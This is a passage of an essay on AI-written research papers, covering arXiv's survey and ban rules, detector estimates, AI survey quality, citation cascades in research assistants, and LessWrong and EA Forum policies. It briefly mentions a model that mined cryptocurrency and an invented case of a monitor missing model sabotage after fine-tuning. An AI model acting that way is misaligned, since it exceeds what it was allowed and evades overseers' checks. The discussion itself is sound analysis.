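In *Attention Authors* (2025), published on 31 October, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of old rules. Its moderators had not often accepted surveys, but had made exceptions for work of academic interest by known researchers. They were now receiving hundreds of surveys a month, and arXiv complained of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

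arXiv gave no figures on how many of these surveys were AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to supply them. They had a language model sort computer science papers by title and abstract, with surveys and position papers in one group and everything else in the other. They then estimated how much of each group was AI-written, using both Pangram and the word-frequency method. These are their results for 2025:

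| Measure | Surveys and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, title and abstract | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Pangram, full text | about 26% | about 16% |
| Word frequencies, corrected | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| Estimated number of AI-written papers | 4,783 | 26,801 |

Surveys had the higher AI share on every measure, though the exact figures are uncertain. Pangram checked only 100 papers a month, and perhaps 100 of the year's total were surveys or position papers, so the 43.3% could be off by nearly ten points either way. That figure also includes papers that Pangram labelled only "Possibly AI". The full-text figures are lower because many authors apparently used a model for the abstract but not for most of the paper.

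The word-frequency estimates needed a correction because the method made far more mistakes on surveys. In papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT, it estimated that 13.1% of surveys and 1.9% of other papers were AI-written. Pangram flagged none from those years. If f is the false positive rate and r is the recall, the corrected share is

(observed share − f) / (r − f)

For example, with perfect recall and f at 13%, an observed share of 37% would become 24/87, or about 28%. Without this correction, the method's errors would account for much of the gap between surveys and other papers.

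Almost six times as many AI-written papers fell outside the survey group as in it, simply because arXiv posts far more ordinary papers. (The counts differ slightly from the study's rounded totals of 12,000 and 141,000 papers, but those totals also give a ratio of about six.) Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

That verdict is a little harsh. By their figures, surveys and position papers were about 8% of computer science papers and 15% of the AI-written ones, so banning them removes about twice as many AI-written papers as a random cut of the same size would. The ban still leaves 85% of the AI-written papers, and more than half of the surveys it removes were not flagged by Pangram. The study also covers only papers that arXiv posted. The researchers asked for data on rejected submissions but did not get any, so nobody outside arXiv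 knows how much of the moderators' time bad surveys were taking.

The rule affects some fields more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society as surveys or position papers, compared with 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision. Much work on AI governance appears in Computers and Society, and governance papers often argue for a policy or review earlier proposals instead of running an experiment. In a separate analysis by topic, "safety research" had the highest share, at 59.7%. This label comes from a general library database and covers more than AI safety, and the researchers found wrong topics for 2 of the 20 papers they checked.

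arXiv's Computers and Society category could lose at most half of its papers, because arXiv still posts surveys and position papers once a journal or conference has accepted them. Those papers are only delayed, but a paper about a bill before a legislature may be useless six months later. Authors whom arXiv turns away can also publish on a forum or their own website, where an AI assistant may still find the text.

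### How AI-written surveys compare with expert ones

Tests of AI-written surveys disagree about whether experts prefer them. They agree more closely on their weaknesses.

Bao and colleagues compared AI-written surveys in computer science and medicine with published human surveys on the same topics. In computer science, their system cited only 20% of the works that the human authors had cited, and 85% of its own references were not on the human list. The commercial system DeepResearch did worse, at 15% and 93%. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean poor coverage, since two experts would also choose different references, and the study doesn't measure how much their lists would overlap. A better measure is the share of the human survey's key points that the AI survey contained, which was 54% in computer science and 57% in medicine for the researchers' system. An AI judge counted these points,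 and it agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample of 30 points.

People who compared the two kinds of survey clearly preferred the human ones. On software engineering, for instance, an evaluator said that the human authors had analysed trends while the AI version "only lists the related work". Evaluators preferred the AI version on one topic, methods for speeding up language models, because its structure was better. But the system used two very old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

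Yang and colleagues got the opposite result with a newer model and a more elaborate system, DeepSurvey, which reads whole papers, compares them in groups, examines their code and revises its own drafts. Four people with relevant academic experience compared a DeepSurvey survey with a human-written one on each of six topics, without knowing which was which. They preferred DeepSurvey's survey overall in 20 of the 24 judgments and found it deeper in all 24. They preferred its writing in only 12, with two ties. Six topics is a small sample, but the preference is too strong to dismiss.

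The evaluators' instructions asked them to read both surveys, not to look up the cited papers. Yang and colleagues measured citation accuracy separately, using an AI judge. For each claim with a citation, the judge decided whether the cited works together supported it. These are the results for DeepSurvey and four earlier systems:

| System | Content score, out of 10 | Cited claims that the sources support |
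|---|---|---|
| DeepSurvey | 8.34 | 63% |
| SurveyForge | 8.07 | 50% |
| AutoSurvey | 7.96 | 44% |
| SurveyX | 6.99 | 19% |
| LiRA | 5.69 | 44% |

Even the best system therefore left more than a third of its cited claims unsupported. Three other AI judges put DeepSurvey's figure at 54%, 62% and 65%, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, though all of them may have been too strict. The comparison gives no figure for human-written surveys. Baethge and Jergas found a much lower error rate in medical papers, but they measured it differently.

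Nearly all of DeepSurvey's citations (99.6%) matched a real publication, so checking that its references exist would not reveal the unsupported claims.

The table also shows that the content score is a poor guide to accuracy. AutoSurvey scored almost 8 out of 10 although its sources supported fewer than half of its cited claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), itself a survey, criticises the usual metrics because they "reward a document that looks like a survey". It adds that no widely adopted generator certifies that its references are free of fabrication and misattribution. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), which scores generated surveys for academic value, found that those with high scores generally had sound citations too. The table partly supports this finding, since the system with the highest content score also had the best-supported claims, but scores can rank systems correctly and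 still be too high for all of them.

AI-written surveys are also weak at judging the studies they describe. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) gave its system the abstracts of exactly the papers that a human survey had cited, which ruled out poor search as the cause. The generated surveys still tended to describe the papers one by one without evaluating them. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had Claude choose the most relevant papers and write a 1,500-word review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but Claude struggled to tell stronger studies from weaker ones. In AI safety, such a survey might list the invented deception probe's 98% accuracy next to the result of a better-controlled study, and readers would probably remember the higher number.

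AI systems increasingly read surveys as well. Yang and colleagues gave a coding agent eight hours to improve neural networks that solve differential equations. The only literature it had was a survey written by DeepSurvey, by SurveyForge or by humans, or it had none at all. The average error was 0.015 with DeepSurvey's survey, 0.065 with the human-written one, 0.129 with no survey and 0.163 with SurveyForge's.

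This result depends on one of the four equations, a wave equation, though the researchers take it as evidence that a deeper survey makes for better research. On the other three, the agent without a survey had a slightly lower average error (0.0165) than the agent with DeepSurvey's (0.0173). On the wave equation, the agent with DeepSurvey's survey searched it for a suitable method, found none, and invented its own. The survey may have helped it think of that method, but each figure is the best of only three runs, so luck could explain much of the difference.

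### What can go wrong between a question and a cited answer

An AI research assistant searches for sources, ranks them, reads some of them, summarises those and attaches citations. It can mislead its user at any of these steps, even if every source it cites is real.

Research assistants give much better answers when they search for papers than when they rely on a model's memory. In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts preferred GPT-4o's answers to expert-written ones 31% of the time without search and 70% of the time when it used the OpenScholar system. But an assistant can find only what its index contains. Bao and colleagues found that searching arXiv alone recovered fewer of the human authors' references than searching Semantic Scholar, a broader database. Some of those references were up to 30 years old, and the main databases may lack such works. When Yang and colleagues replaced DeepSurvey's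 search with a fixed database, the share of supported claims fell from 63% to 45%, a bigger drop than from removing any other part of the system. A poor search apparently leaves the model with papers that are only loosely related to what it is writing about.

An academic index is also likely to miss forum posts. A general web search will find them, along with many pages that merely repeat them.

Many systems rank papers by how closely their abstracts resemble the question, which measures relevance but not quality. Bao and colleagues found that this method favoured recent papers with few citations, and that giving weight to citations and reputation brought the selection closer to what human authors had chosen. But in AI safety, that weighting would lower the rank of a sound new preprint by an unknown researcher and raise the rank of a famous paper whose error has since been exposed.

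Assistants may also favour AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two products, films or academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to pick the option that a model had described. An assistant with this preference could choose a polished AI summary over the paper it summarises. The size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain, because the experiment included models as old as GPT-3.5 and choosing between two descriptions is much simpler than ranking search results.

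Many survey generators read only titles and abstracts, and copyright limits how many full papers they can obtain. An assistant that reads only the abstract will miss a limitation discussed only in the body of the paper. Full text doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. When Yang and colleagues restricted DeepSurvey to abstracts, its depth score fell from 7.9 to 7.2, but the share of supported claims fell only from 63% to 60%.

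An assistant also needs to check for retractions. Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. An assistant could keep citing the book from an old copy in its index or from a survey based on it, even if it checked that the book exists.

A model can attribute an idea to one retrieved paper when it came from another. Software can catch some of these mix-ups by comparing each claim with its source. Tay thinks it is harder to detect when a model cites the right paper but misreads or overstates it. Another model can check whether the source supports the sentence, but no such check is foolproof. The biomedical answers in *OpenBioRQ* showed that the problem is common.

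Dedicated academic tools have largely solved the problem of invented references. Tay took 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and used a program to check them against official records. The program matched 93 of the 100, 14 of them with minor errors such as a wrong year. Tay checked the other seven by hand and found that all were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or a garbled title. Two 2024 studies that Tay cites had reached the same conclusion about the tools Elicit and SciSpace.

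With none invented in 100, the true rate could still be almost 4%, and Tay calls the test small and informal. But there is good reason to expect a low rate, because these tools don't leave the bibliography to the model. The program gives each retrieved paper a label, such as R1, and the model uses those labels in its answer. Ordinary code then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved paper. If one doesn't, the model has to try again. Once every label passes, the code fills in the authors, title and link.

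This check guarantees only that the paper was among the search results. If a database includes AI-written papers about studies that never happened, the code will accept those too.

### How one result becomes three sources

Several small failures can combine, as in this invented example. Researchers post a preprint about a monitor, a model that checks another model for signs of sabotage. After they fine-tuned five models on new data, the monitor missed more sabotage in two of them. They write that the effect "may depend on our prompts".

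An AI-written survey summarizes this preprint in one sentence, "Fine-tuning makes models harder to monitor." A reader then cites the survey in a forum post arguing that developers can't rely on monitors after fine-tuning. When a user asks a research assistant whether fine-tuning makes models harder to monitor, it finds the preprint, the survey and the post, and answers that three sources agree that it does, even though the post took the claim from the survey, which was summarizing the preprint.

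All three references are real, and the assistant did retrieve them. A stricter check, of whether each source supports the answer, would make matters worse. The survey and the post both state the claim without qualification, so they would pass. The preprint supports only a weaker claim, so it might fail. If it did, the assistant would drop the only source with data.

The preprint, the survey and the post all rely on one experiment, so finding the claim in the survey and the post adds almost nothing to the evidence. If the experiment's prompts caused the effect, all three are misleading. The researchers might later test more prompts, find that the effect disappears and publish a corrected preprint. The survey and the post would still make the original claim, and the assistant could then report that two of three sources support it.

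People made this mistake long before AI assistants existed. But an assistant makes it easier to miss, because the user sees a short answer with three working links and has little reason to open them.

The assistant could avoid the error by following each source's references back to an experiment and counting experiments instead of documents. Here the post links to the survey, which cites the preprint, so the assistant should report that one preprint found the effect in two of five models. The tools for this partly exist, since DeepSurvey already follows citations in both directions to find papers. But the method would fail if the post had no link or if the survey had cited the wrong paper.

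## The rules on AI-written text at forums, preprint servers and journals

Readers trace claims back to people as well as to experiments. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) gives the example of David, who wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, she is the only accuser and the person David should question. TsviBT argues that readers can't do this with model-written text, because no person was thinking the thoughts it expresses.

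LessWrong's moderators later used this argument to justify new rules. The rules at preprint servers and journals focus less on who chose the words than on whether anyone checked a paper and how many papers one person may submit.

### Why it might matter who wrote a sentence

TsviBT notes that people can't check most of what they read, so they rely on the author and keep a rough record of how reliable that author is on each subject. Someone who makes a claim in public therefore stakes some reputation on it. Readers can ask what the author meant by a word, which alternatives the author rejected, and how sure the author is. An author who let a model write the sentence may have no answers, so two identical texts can deserve different treatment depending on how they were written.

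The essay also argues that nobody has a good reason to post model-written text. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know whether it is true. An author who has investigated it could write something better in their own words. If the text contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that an author who has investigated could write something better is the weakest, because a careful researcher may write poor English or have no time to write.

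TsviBT also makes the stronger claim that, as of 2025, language models had no thinking of the relevant kind behind their words. Commenters disputed this, and one pointed to GPT-5 writing code and correcting its own mistakes on a scientific task. But even if models have minds, their text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it, so the case against passing it off as one's own still holds. Another commenter observed that nearly the same would apply to a human ghostwriter, but that ghostwriters had never become a problem because they cost far more than a model.

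A more serious objection is that readers can check much writing against the world. One commenter on the essay imagined two posts. The first disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in arithmetic, with a 2,000-digit number that any reader can easily verify. The second collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model produced both posts, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless.

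AI safety research includes both kinds of claim. Lawsen's point about the River Crossing puzzle is like the number, since a short program can confirm it. Alibaba's story of a model that mined cryptocurrency is like the veterans' accounts. Most papers fall in between. It hardly matters who worded the description of a released dataset, but it matters a great deal who wrote "we read the transcripts, and the model seemed to know that it was being tested". If nobody read the transcripts, that sentence is false, and readers may not be able to tell from the data.

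People also write things that they don't believe on reflection. A LessWrong commenter remarked that someone who writes without AI may still reread a sentence and find that it isn't what they meant. Baethge and Jergas found that medical researchers were misrepresenting their sources long before chatbots. Still, someone who wrote a careless sentence can usually explain what they were trying to say, while someone who only approved a model's sentence may discover, when asked, that they never had a view.

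Most real cases mix human and model writing. LessWrong's moderators had featured a post that its author, Buck, had drafted with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited substantially. The commenter with the two imaginary posts said that two of its first-person passages, including one about spending a lot of time online as a teenager, were the kind of text that would lose its value if a model had written it. Buck then published the draft from before Claude's involvement, which contained both passages word for word. That draft showed that the passages were honest testimony, even though the post was partly model-written. A detector score could not have shown this.

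### LessWrong's labelled blocks

Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put a model's output in a block labelled with the model's name. Text counts as human if a person wrote it without borrowing a model's language, even if a model helped to find the facts or develop the arguments. A model may suggest changes to a few individual sentences, but if it rewrites several in a row or adds paragraphs, the result belongs in a block.

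The moderators are strict about editing by models because the edits often change the meaning. A model may add a qualifier or swap a word for a near-synonym, and the author may not notice. The moderators tell people who aren't fluent in written English to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation.

LessWrong enforces the rule with an automatic screen that rejects posts scoring above a threshold for unlabelled AI text. The screen also covers established users, for whom the moderators admit they enforced the previous rule very inconsistently. If a new user's post consists mostly of model output, the moderators are unlikely to approve it, even if everything is labelled correctly.

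An established interpretability researcher objected that the rule, as they read it, would cover several of their own popular posts. The researcher often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and edits the result until it sounds right. The model had helped substantially, and their edits had ranged from light to heavy. They thought a label would make readers dismiss such posts as slop, and said that in practice they would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. They would have preferred a tag showing how much a model had contributed.

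A moderator answered that a tag such as "50% AI written" would be almost useless, because the point of the policy was to keep posts as testimony. The researcher then offered to vouch for the content as if they had written every word. The moderator didn't trust people in general to judge this correctly, especially as models become more persuasive, but said authors could ask for permission to leave out the blocks. The moderators also looked at the four posts the researcher had linked, found them fine, and said the automatic screen would not have flagged any of them. One moderator added that cleaning up dictation was a completely different use of a model, which the moderators had not considered when writing the policy.

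The moderators' answer was sensible for those four posts, but it leaves the rule unclear. The rule depends on who produced the words, while the moderators cleared the posts partly because of how the posts read and would have scored. An unknown author could use the same method, get a draft that sounds more like Gemini, and have it rejected. That might be the right result if authors check such drafts less carefully, but nobody has shown that they do.

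The moderator's doubts about self-assessment have some support from another LessWrong user, who was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts. This user also dictated drafts and had Claude clean them up, and at first approved the results, seeing no difference from their normal writing. On rereading them, they called the drafts "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. Rather than Claude, they mostly blamed their dictation, which had left out too much for anyone else to follow. This is one person's experience, but it shows that an author can sincerely vouch for a draft and be wrong.

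When the blocks were introduced, many readers couldn't see them because they differed from ordinary text mainly in typeface. Several users said they couldn't tell where a block ended, and one thought the label applied to a single sentence. A user who reads the site through a feed reader asked for a plain-text marker because the feed didn't display the blocks at all. An AI research assistant that extracts only the words from a page could also lose the labels, and would then pass on a model's text as the author's.

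### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum at first asked authors to disclose AI writing. According to the second version of its policy, dated 3 July (EA Forum, 2026), this failed because some people added disclosures when they had used a model only for research, or not at all, while others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The forum now runs the AI-text detector Pangram on every new post and assigns one of four categories: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written".

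The moderators describe this as a liberal policy, between banning AI text and leaving everything to readers' votes. They set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing go unlabeled. Authors can save a draft to see its label in advance, and can dispute the label with the moderators.

The two forums treat the same conduct quite differently:

| What the author does | LessWrong | EA Forum |
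|---|---|---|
| Uses a model to find facts, checks them and writes the text | No label | No label expected |
| Has a model rewrite several sentences in a row | Must use a block | Label depends on the score |
| Posts a model's expansion of an outline without editing it | Must use a block; approval unlikely for new users | Label depends on the score; moderators hide the post from the front page if it is bad |
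| Leaves high-scoring text unlabelled | Automatic rejection | Automatic label |

The EA Forum's system is fairer to honest authors in one respect. On LessWrong, an author who labels model output loses some readers, who skip the labelled blocks, and an author who hides it can avoid that loss if the screen misses it. The EA Forum's label doesn't depend on what the author admits. A mistake also does less harm there, because a wrongly flagged post still appears. LessWrong's rejection is closer to the rule for NeurIPS position papers, where a high score could keep a paper out.

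An EA Forum label is only a detector score put into words, so it has all the weaknesses of such scores. Karr and colleagues found that an earlier version of Pangram flagged most abstracts in which a model had only improved the author's wording, so the label will probably appear on posts by some careful people who wanted better English. The preview also lets an author reword and re-save a draft until the label disappears. The moderators call Pangram "remarkably accurate" in their experience, but they give no figures, and they would rarely learn of AI text that it had missed.

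Commenters disagreed about whether the forum was labelling the right thing. One argued that someone who restates a model's bad reasoning in their own words avoids the label, while someone who checks every claim but revises the wording with a model many times gets it. Another replied that votes can sort good research from bad, but readers also want to know whether they are talking to a person, and they can't tell for themselves whose words they are reading. Both concerns are valid, but the first matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a safety result, and the label does little to address it.

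Neither forum seems to have published how many posts it has rejected or labelled, or how many of those decisions its moderators reversed. Those numbers would be the easiest way to find out whether the rules work.

### arXiv's ban for unchecked output

arXiv lets authors use language models as long as they report any significant use. Each author takes full responsibility for the whole paper, however they produced it. A model can't take responsibility, so arXiv tells authors not to list one as a co-author, as Lawsen did with "C. Opus".

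In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), his examples were fabricated references and remarks that a chatbot had left in the text, such as a note to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. After the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them.

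arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder procedure to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers only in some cases, usually until the author has submitted three. He also presented the ban as stricter enforcement of existing standards. arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report those that it misses.

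The ban has an advantage over the forums' rules because its evidence doesn't depend on style. Anyone can look up a reference or read a leftover chatbot remark, and a careful author can use a model throughout without risking a ban. But the ban catches very little. A model-written paper with real references and invented results would pass, and so would the paper about the deception probe. Dietterich said that unchecked output "means we can't trust anything in the paper". That is a reasonable attitude for a reader but a somewhat harsh verdict, since most of the affected papers that Topaz and colleagues found had only one or two fabricated references.

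Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban to thousands of papers a year. A rough calculation supports him. GPTZero found fabricated references in about 1% of accepted NeurIPS papers. If 1% of the 40,363 papers arXiv received in September 2026 had them, there would be about 400 cases that month. When GPTZero scanned ICLR submissions, people confirmed the problem in only 50 of the 90 papers it flagged. At that rate, staff would have to examine more than 700 papers to find the 400, and then deal with the appeals. They can't skip the manual checks, because automatic ones can go as badly wrong as İlter's first audit did.

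Richardson also argues that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, authors will have little reason to change. This is less convincing, at least for people who care about their careers. Checking a bibliography takes perhaps an hour, and a year without arXiv would be a serious loss for a machine learning researcher, so even a small risk of a ban should justify the hour. The threat is much weaker against paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, because their customers may need only one publication. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin nevertheless welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills.

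arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, so a supervisor who did nothing wrong could be suspended because a student pasted in a bad reference. It makes exceptions for people whose names someone added without their consent and for collaborations of thousands of people, where it leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. Safety researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour may also find it harder than others to meet a requirement for prior peer review through a journal, since the Alignment Journal, for one, commonly rejects such evaluations without review.

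There is no direct evidence yet that the ban has changed what authors do. The obvious test is to repeat the audit by Zhao and colleagues on arXiv papers from before and after May 2026. A fall in fabricated references would be encouraging, although newer models with search access might have caused it anyway. Sigurðsson warns that arXiv's own tools will not stay useful for long, because models improve and authors adapt.

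### Limits on the number of papers

Banning people for submitting unchecked AI output doesn't stop anyone from submitting too many papers that they have checked. AI tools can write papers much faster than moderators can read them. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, recalls that the researcher Raphael Wimmer had an AI tool write up an experiment he had never carried out in 54 seconds.

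Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, on top of an older limit of three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the monthly cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out how many papers an author can reasonably produce with AI. Before the cap, moderators slowed down individual authors at their own discretion. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

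闻乐 explains that a rejected paper counts toward arXiv's submission limit, because moderators have already spent time on it, but a paper doesn't count if its author withdraws it before arXiv announces it. All subject categories share the same limit, and arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines. Each paper counts only toward the limit of the person who submits it, not those of the co-authors.

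Teams can easily avoid the cap because it applies to each submitting account. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Five colleagues who write everything together could post ten papers a month, while an independent researcher could post two. Even two a month is 24 a year, more than most people could write without help, so the cap mainly stops extreme cases. FARS, an automated system that wrote roughly one paper every two hours, could produce more than 300 a month, but a single account could submit only two of them.

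Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have rather than how much research people are doing. This would be a strong objection to a limit on arXiv's total intake, but the cap applies to individuals. Most researchers will never reach it, though it will delay someone who has five sound results in a month and nobody else to submit some of them. Papers are also delayed without a cap. Dietterich says, in a statement that Gault quotes, that the flood of low-quality papers can hold up good ones for days or weeks.

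Despite the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4.4% more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays. At the recent average growth rate of 40% a year, submissions would rise by about 2.8% in a typical month. One month is weak evidence of the cap's effect, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and some authors may have found a colleague to submit for them.

The total number of submissions is a poor measure of whether the cap works. Suppose 300 people had each been sending eight papers a month. The cap would remove 1,800 papers, or about 4% of the total, and ordinary growth could hide this within two months. But if those papers were unusually bad, the moderators would notice the difference at once. arXiv could settle whether the cap works by publishing how many papers it rejected and how long authors waited, before and after October.

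Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers all year round, has adopted quotas that are harder to avoid. Each researcher has an annual budget, and every paper uses up part of the budget of every author. The charge per author falls as the number of authors rises. A single-author paper costs half a year's budget, and a paper with nine authors costs each of them a ninth. The journal accepts a submission for review only if

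c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ 1

holds for every author, where each c is the charge for one of that author's papers in the calendar year, including the new one. One single-author paper and four nine-author papers come to 1/2 + 4/9, or about 0.94, which is allowed. A fifth nine-author paper would bring the total to about 1.06, which is not.

Taking turns to submit doesn't help under this rule, because each paper counts against every author's allowance. Adding names helps a little. A person with eight willing friends could submit nine papers a year instead of two, but the friends would have no allowance left for their own papers. Counted per person, the rule isn't hard on people who work alone. Nine people working alone can submit 18 papers a year between them, compared with nine if they always write together.

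Active reviewers and editors get twice the budget. This seems fair, because the journal is short of reviewers' time and authors who supply more of it can use more. It could also attract people who sign up to review only for the extra budget and let a model write their reviews, so TMLR would have to monitor review quality. It will be hard to judge whether the quotas improve the papers until they have run for a full year.

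A journal could test whether authors understand their own papers by asking them, for example, why they left out a particular control or which run produced a number. No quota tests this, and it would come closer to TsviBT's idea of testimony than any label or detector score. The conversation would have to be live, because authors could otherwise paste the questions into a chatbot, and someone on the journal's side would need to know the paper well enough to judge the answers. A good answer would show that a person stands behind the claim, but the claim could still be wrong.

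### Publishing the names behind rejected papers

The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop want authors to be accountable for every paper they submit, including rejected ones. Most conferences publish author names only for accepted papers, so a person can submit six careless papers, have them all rejected and lose nothing. The chairs propose that organisers publish author names for every submission once anonymous review is over. They suggest organisers could also publish the results of automatic checks, such as detector scores and suspected fabricated references.

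Authors do seem to dislike this kind of attention, since nearly all those the chairs asked refused to let their high-scoring abstracts be published. But people who had written a paper with care might also refuse to have it presented as an example of AI writing.

ICLR already does most of what the chairs propose. It told authors in its 2026 rules that it would publish their names with all papers, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Pangram still flagged more than half of the text as AI-written in 9% of that year's submissions. Naming authors doesn't stop people from submitting AI-written papers, though there might have been more of them without it. A commenter on the chairs' analysis doubted that most of the authors now flooding the field care about their reputation. Naming may also make little difference to those who already post their papers on arXiv under their own names before any conference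 has judged them.

Public rejections would mostly hurt newcomers. An experienced researcher's reputation can survive one, but for a student it might be the only thing that comes up when an employer searches for their name. Some newcomers would respond by checking their work more carefully, and others by not submitting unusual ideas.

Publishing detector scores next to names would be worse. A false flag would stay on the record after the detector company had fixed the fault, and readers would take a high score as proof of carelessness when the author might have asked a model to improve the English. Publishing a list of a paper's fabricated references would be much better, as long as a person has confirmed them first, because any reader can look one up and see that the work doesn't exist.

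## How to weigh a source whose authorship is uncertain

Whatever rules forums, preprint servers and journals adopt, readers will still come across papers without knowing how much of the text a model wrote or whether anyone checked it. Some people think readers should judge only the content. Others discount anything that looks model-written, or rely on authors and venues with a reputation to lose.

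### The content, the prose or the author

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* defends judging a source by its content. An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to have good arguments, so once a reader can follow the argument itself, the expert's name adds little. Lawsen's point about the River Crossing puzzle was correct even though it appeared in a joke paper with a chatbot as first author. Judging only the content also treats an unknown student and a famous laboratory alike, and it doesn't depend on a detector of AI-written text.

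But readers seldom have the whole argument. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between specialists, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on seeing that the stranger is blindfolded, even though the words haven't changed. Likewise, the claim "We read the transcripts" is worth believing only if somebody read them.

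People who discount model-written text can cite evidence that it is worse on average. At the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, rejected papers had higher AI-detector scores than accepted ones, and most of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown* failed an integrity audit. A reader with fifty preprints and one afternoon has to skip most of them, and will probably miss less good work by skipping the ones that sound like a chatbot than by skipping at random.

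However, this signal gets weaker as more people use models. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of biomedical papers contain some AI-assisted wording. Suppose that 40% of all papers were sound, including all of the 11% without such wording. Even then, finding AI-assisted wording in a paper would lower the chance that it is sound only from 40% to 33%.

Relying on accountable authors makes the most sense when a claim is hard to check. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. A reader can judge a record without being an expert if some of the author's earlier claims have since become easy to check, such as a forecast of what models would be able to do by a certain date. *AICID* (2026) proposes making AI authors similarly accountable by giving each a permanent identifier linked to the people who operate it, so readers could find out who was behind a careless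 system.

Accountable authors can still have reasons to slant their conclusions. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI safety, many of the most prominent authors have reputations to protect but are not independent, because they work for the companies whose models they test.

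Readers should judge a claim by its content where they can check it with reasonable effort, and give more weight to the author's record where they can't. Suspicion about the prose is mainly useful for deciding what to read or check first.

### How much review and a rerun should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a finding is sound divided by the probability that it isn't:

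new odds = old odds × P(evidence if sound) / P(evidence if unsound)

A paper's acceptance means little to a reader who doesn't know what share of unsound papers the reviewers accept. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of findings of a certain kind hold up, so the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 50% of the unsound ones, acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.6 and raises the reader's confidence from 40% to about 52%. If they accept only 20% of the unsound papers, acceptance multiplies the odds by 4 and raises confidence to about 73%.

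Real figures for how often findings hold up are scarce. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers, which succeeded for 49.3% of the papers. These papers had already appeared in journals, so the figure is best compared with the 52% after review. It comes from social science, and nobody seems to have a comparable figure for AI safety.

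Now suppose someone independently reruns the experiment. A rerun succeeds for 90% of sound findings and 10% of unsound ones, so a success multiplies the odds that the finding is sound by 9. That raises confidence from 52% to about 91% if the review was lenient, and from 73% to 96% if it was strict, so the gap between them shrinks from 21 percentage points to 5.

Authorship matters less for the same reason. Suppose that half of an established author's findings hold up, but only a quarter of those by an unknown author who may have left all the work to a model. The reader's confidence would change as follows:

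| | Established author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50% | 25% |
| After one successful check | 90% | 75% |
| After two independent successful checks | 99% | 96% |

The established author's odds are still three times as high after both checks, but the difference between 96% and 99% affects far fewer decisions than the difference between 25% and 50%. The second check has to be independent of the first. Running the same code again on the same data would almost certainly succeed, so it would add almost no evidence.

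A check supports a claim only if it could have failed had the claim been false. Rerunning the invented deception probe experiment would give the same accuracy whether or not the probe detects deception. The rerun therefore multiplies the odds that the probe detects deception by 1, and a reader who thought this was 52% likely should still think so.

### What a check costs

AI agents have greatly reduced the work involved in some of these checks. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), agents worked through 111 published computational physics papers and matched 75.8% of 571 numerical claims to within 5%. They attempted only calculations that fitted their time budget, so the easier ones are probably overrepresented. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents redid social-science analyses without the original code. The strongest models got more than 40% of the coefficients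 and standard errors they produced exactly right after rounding.

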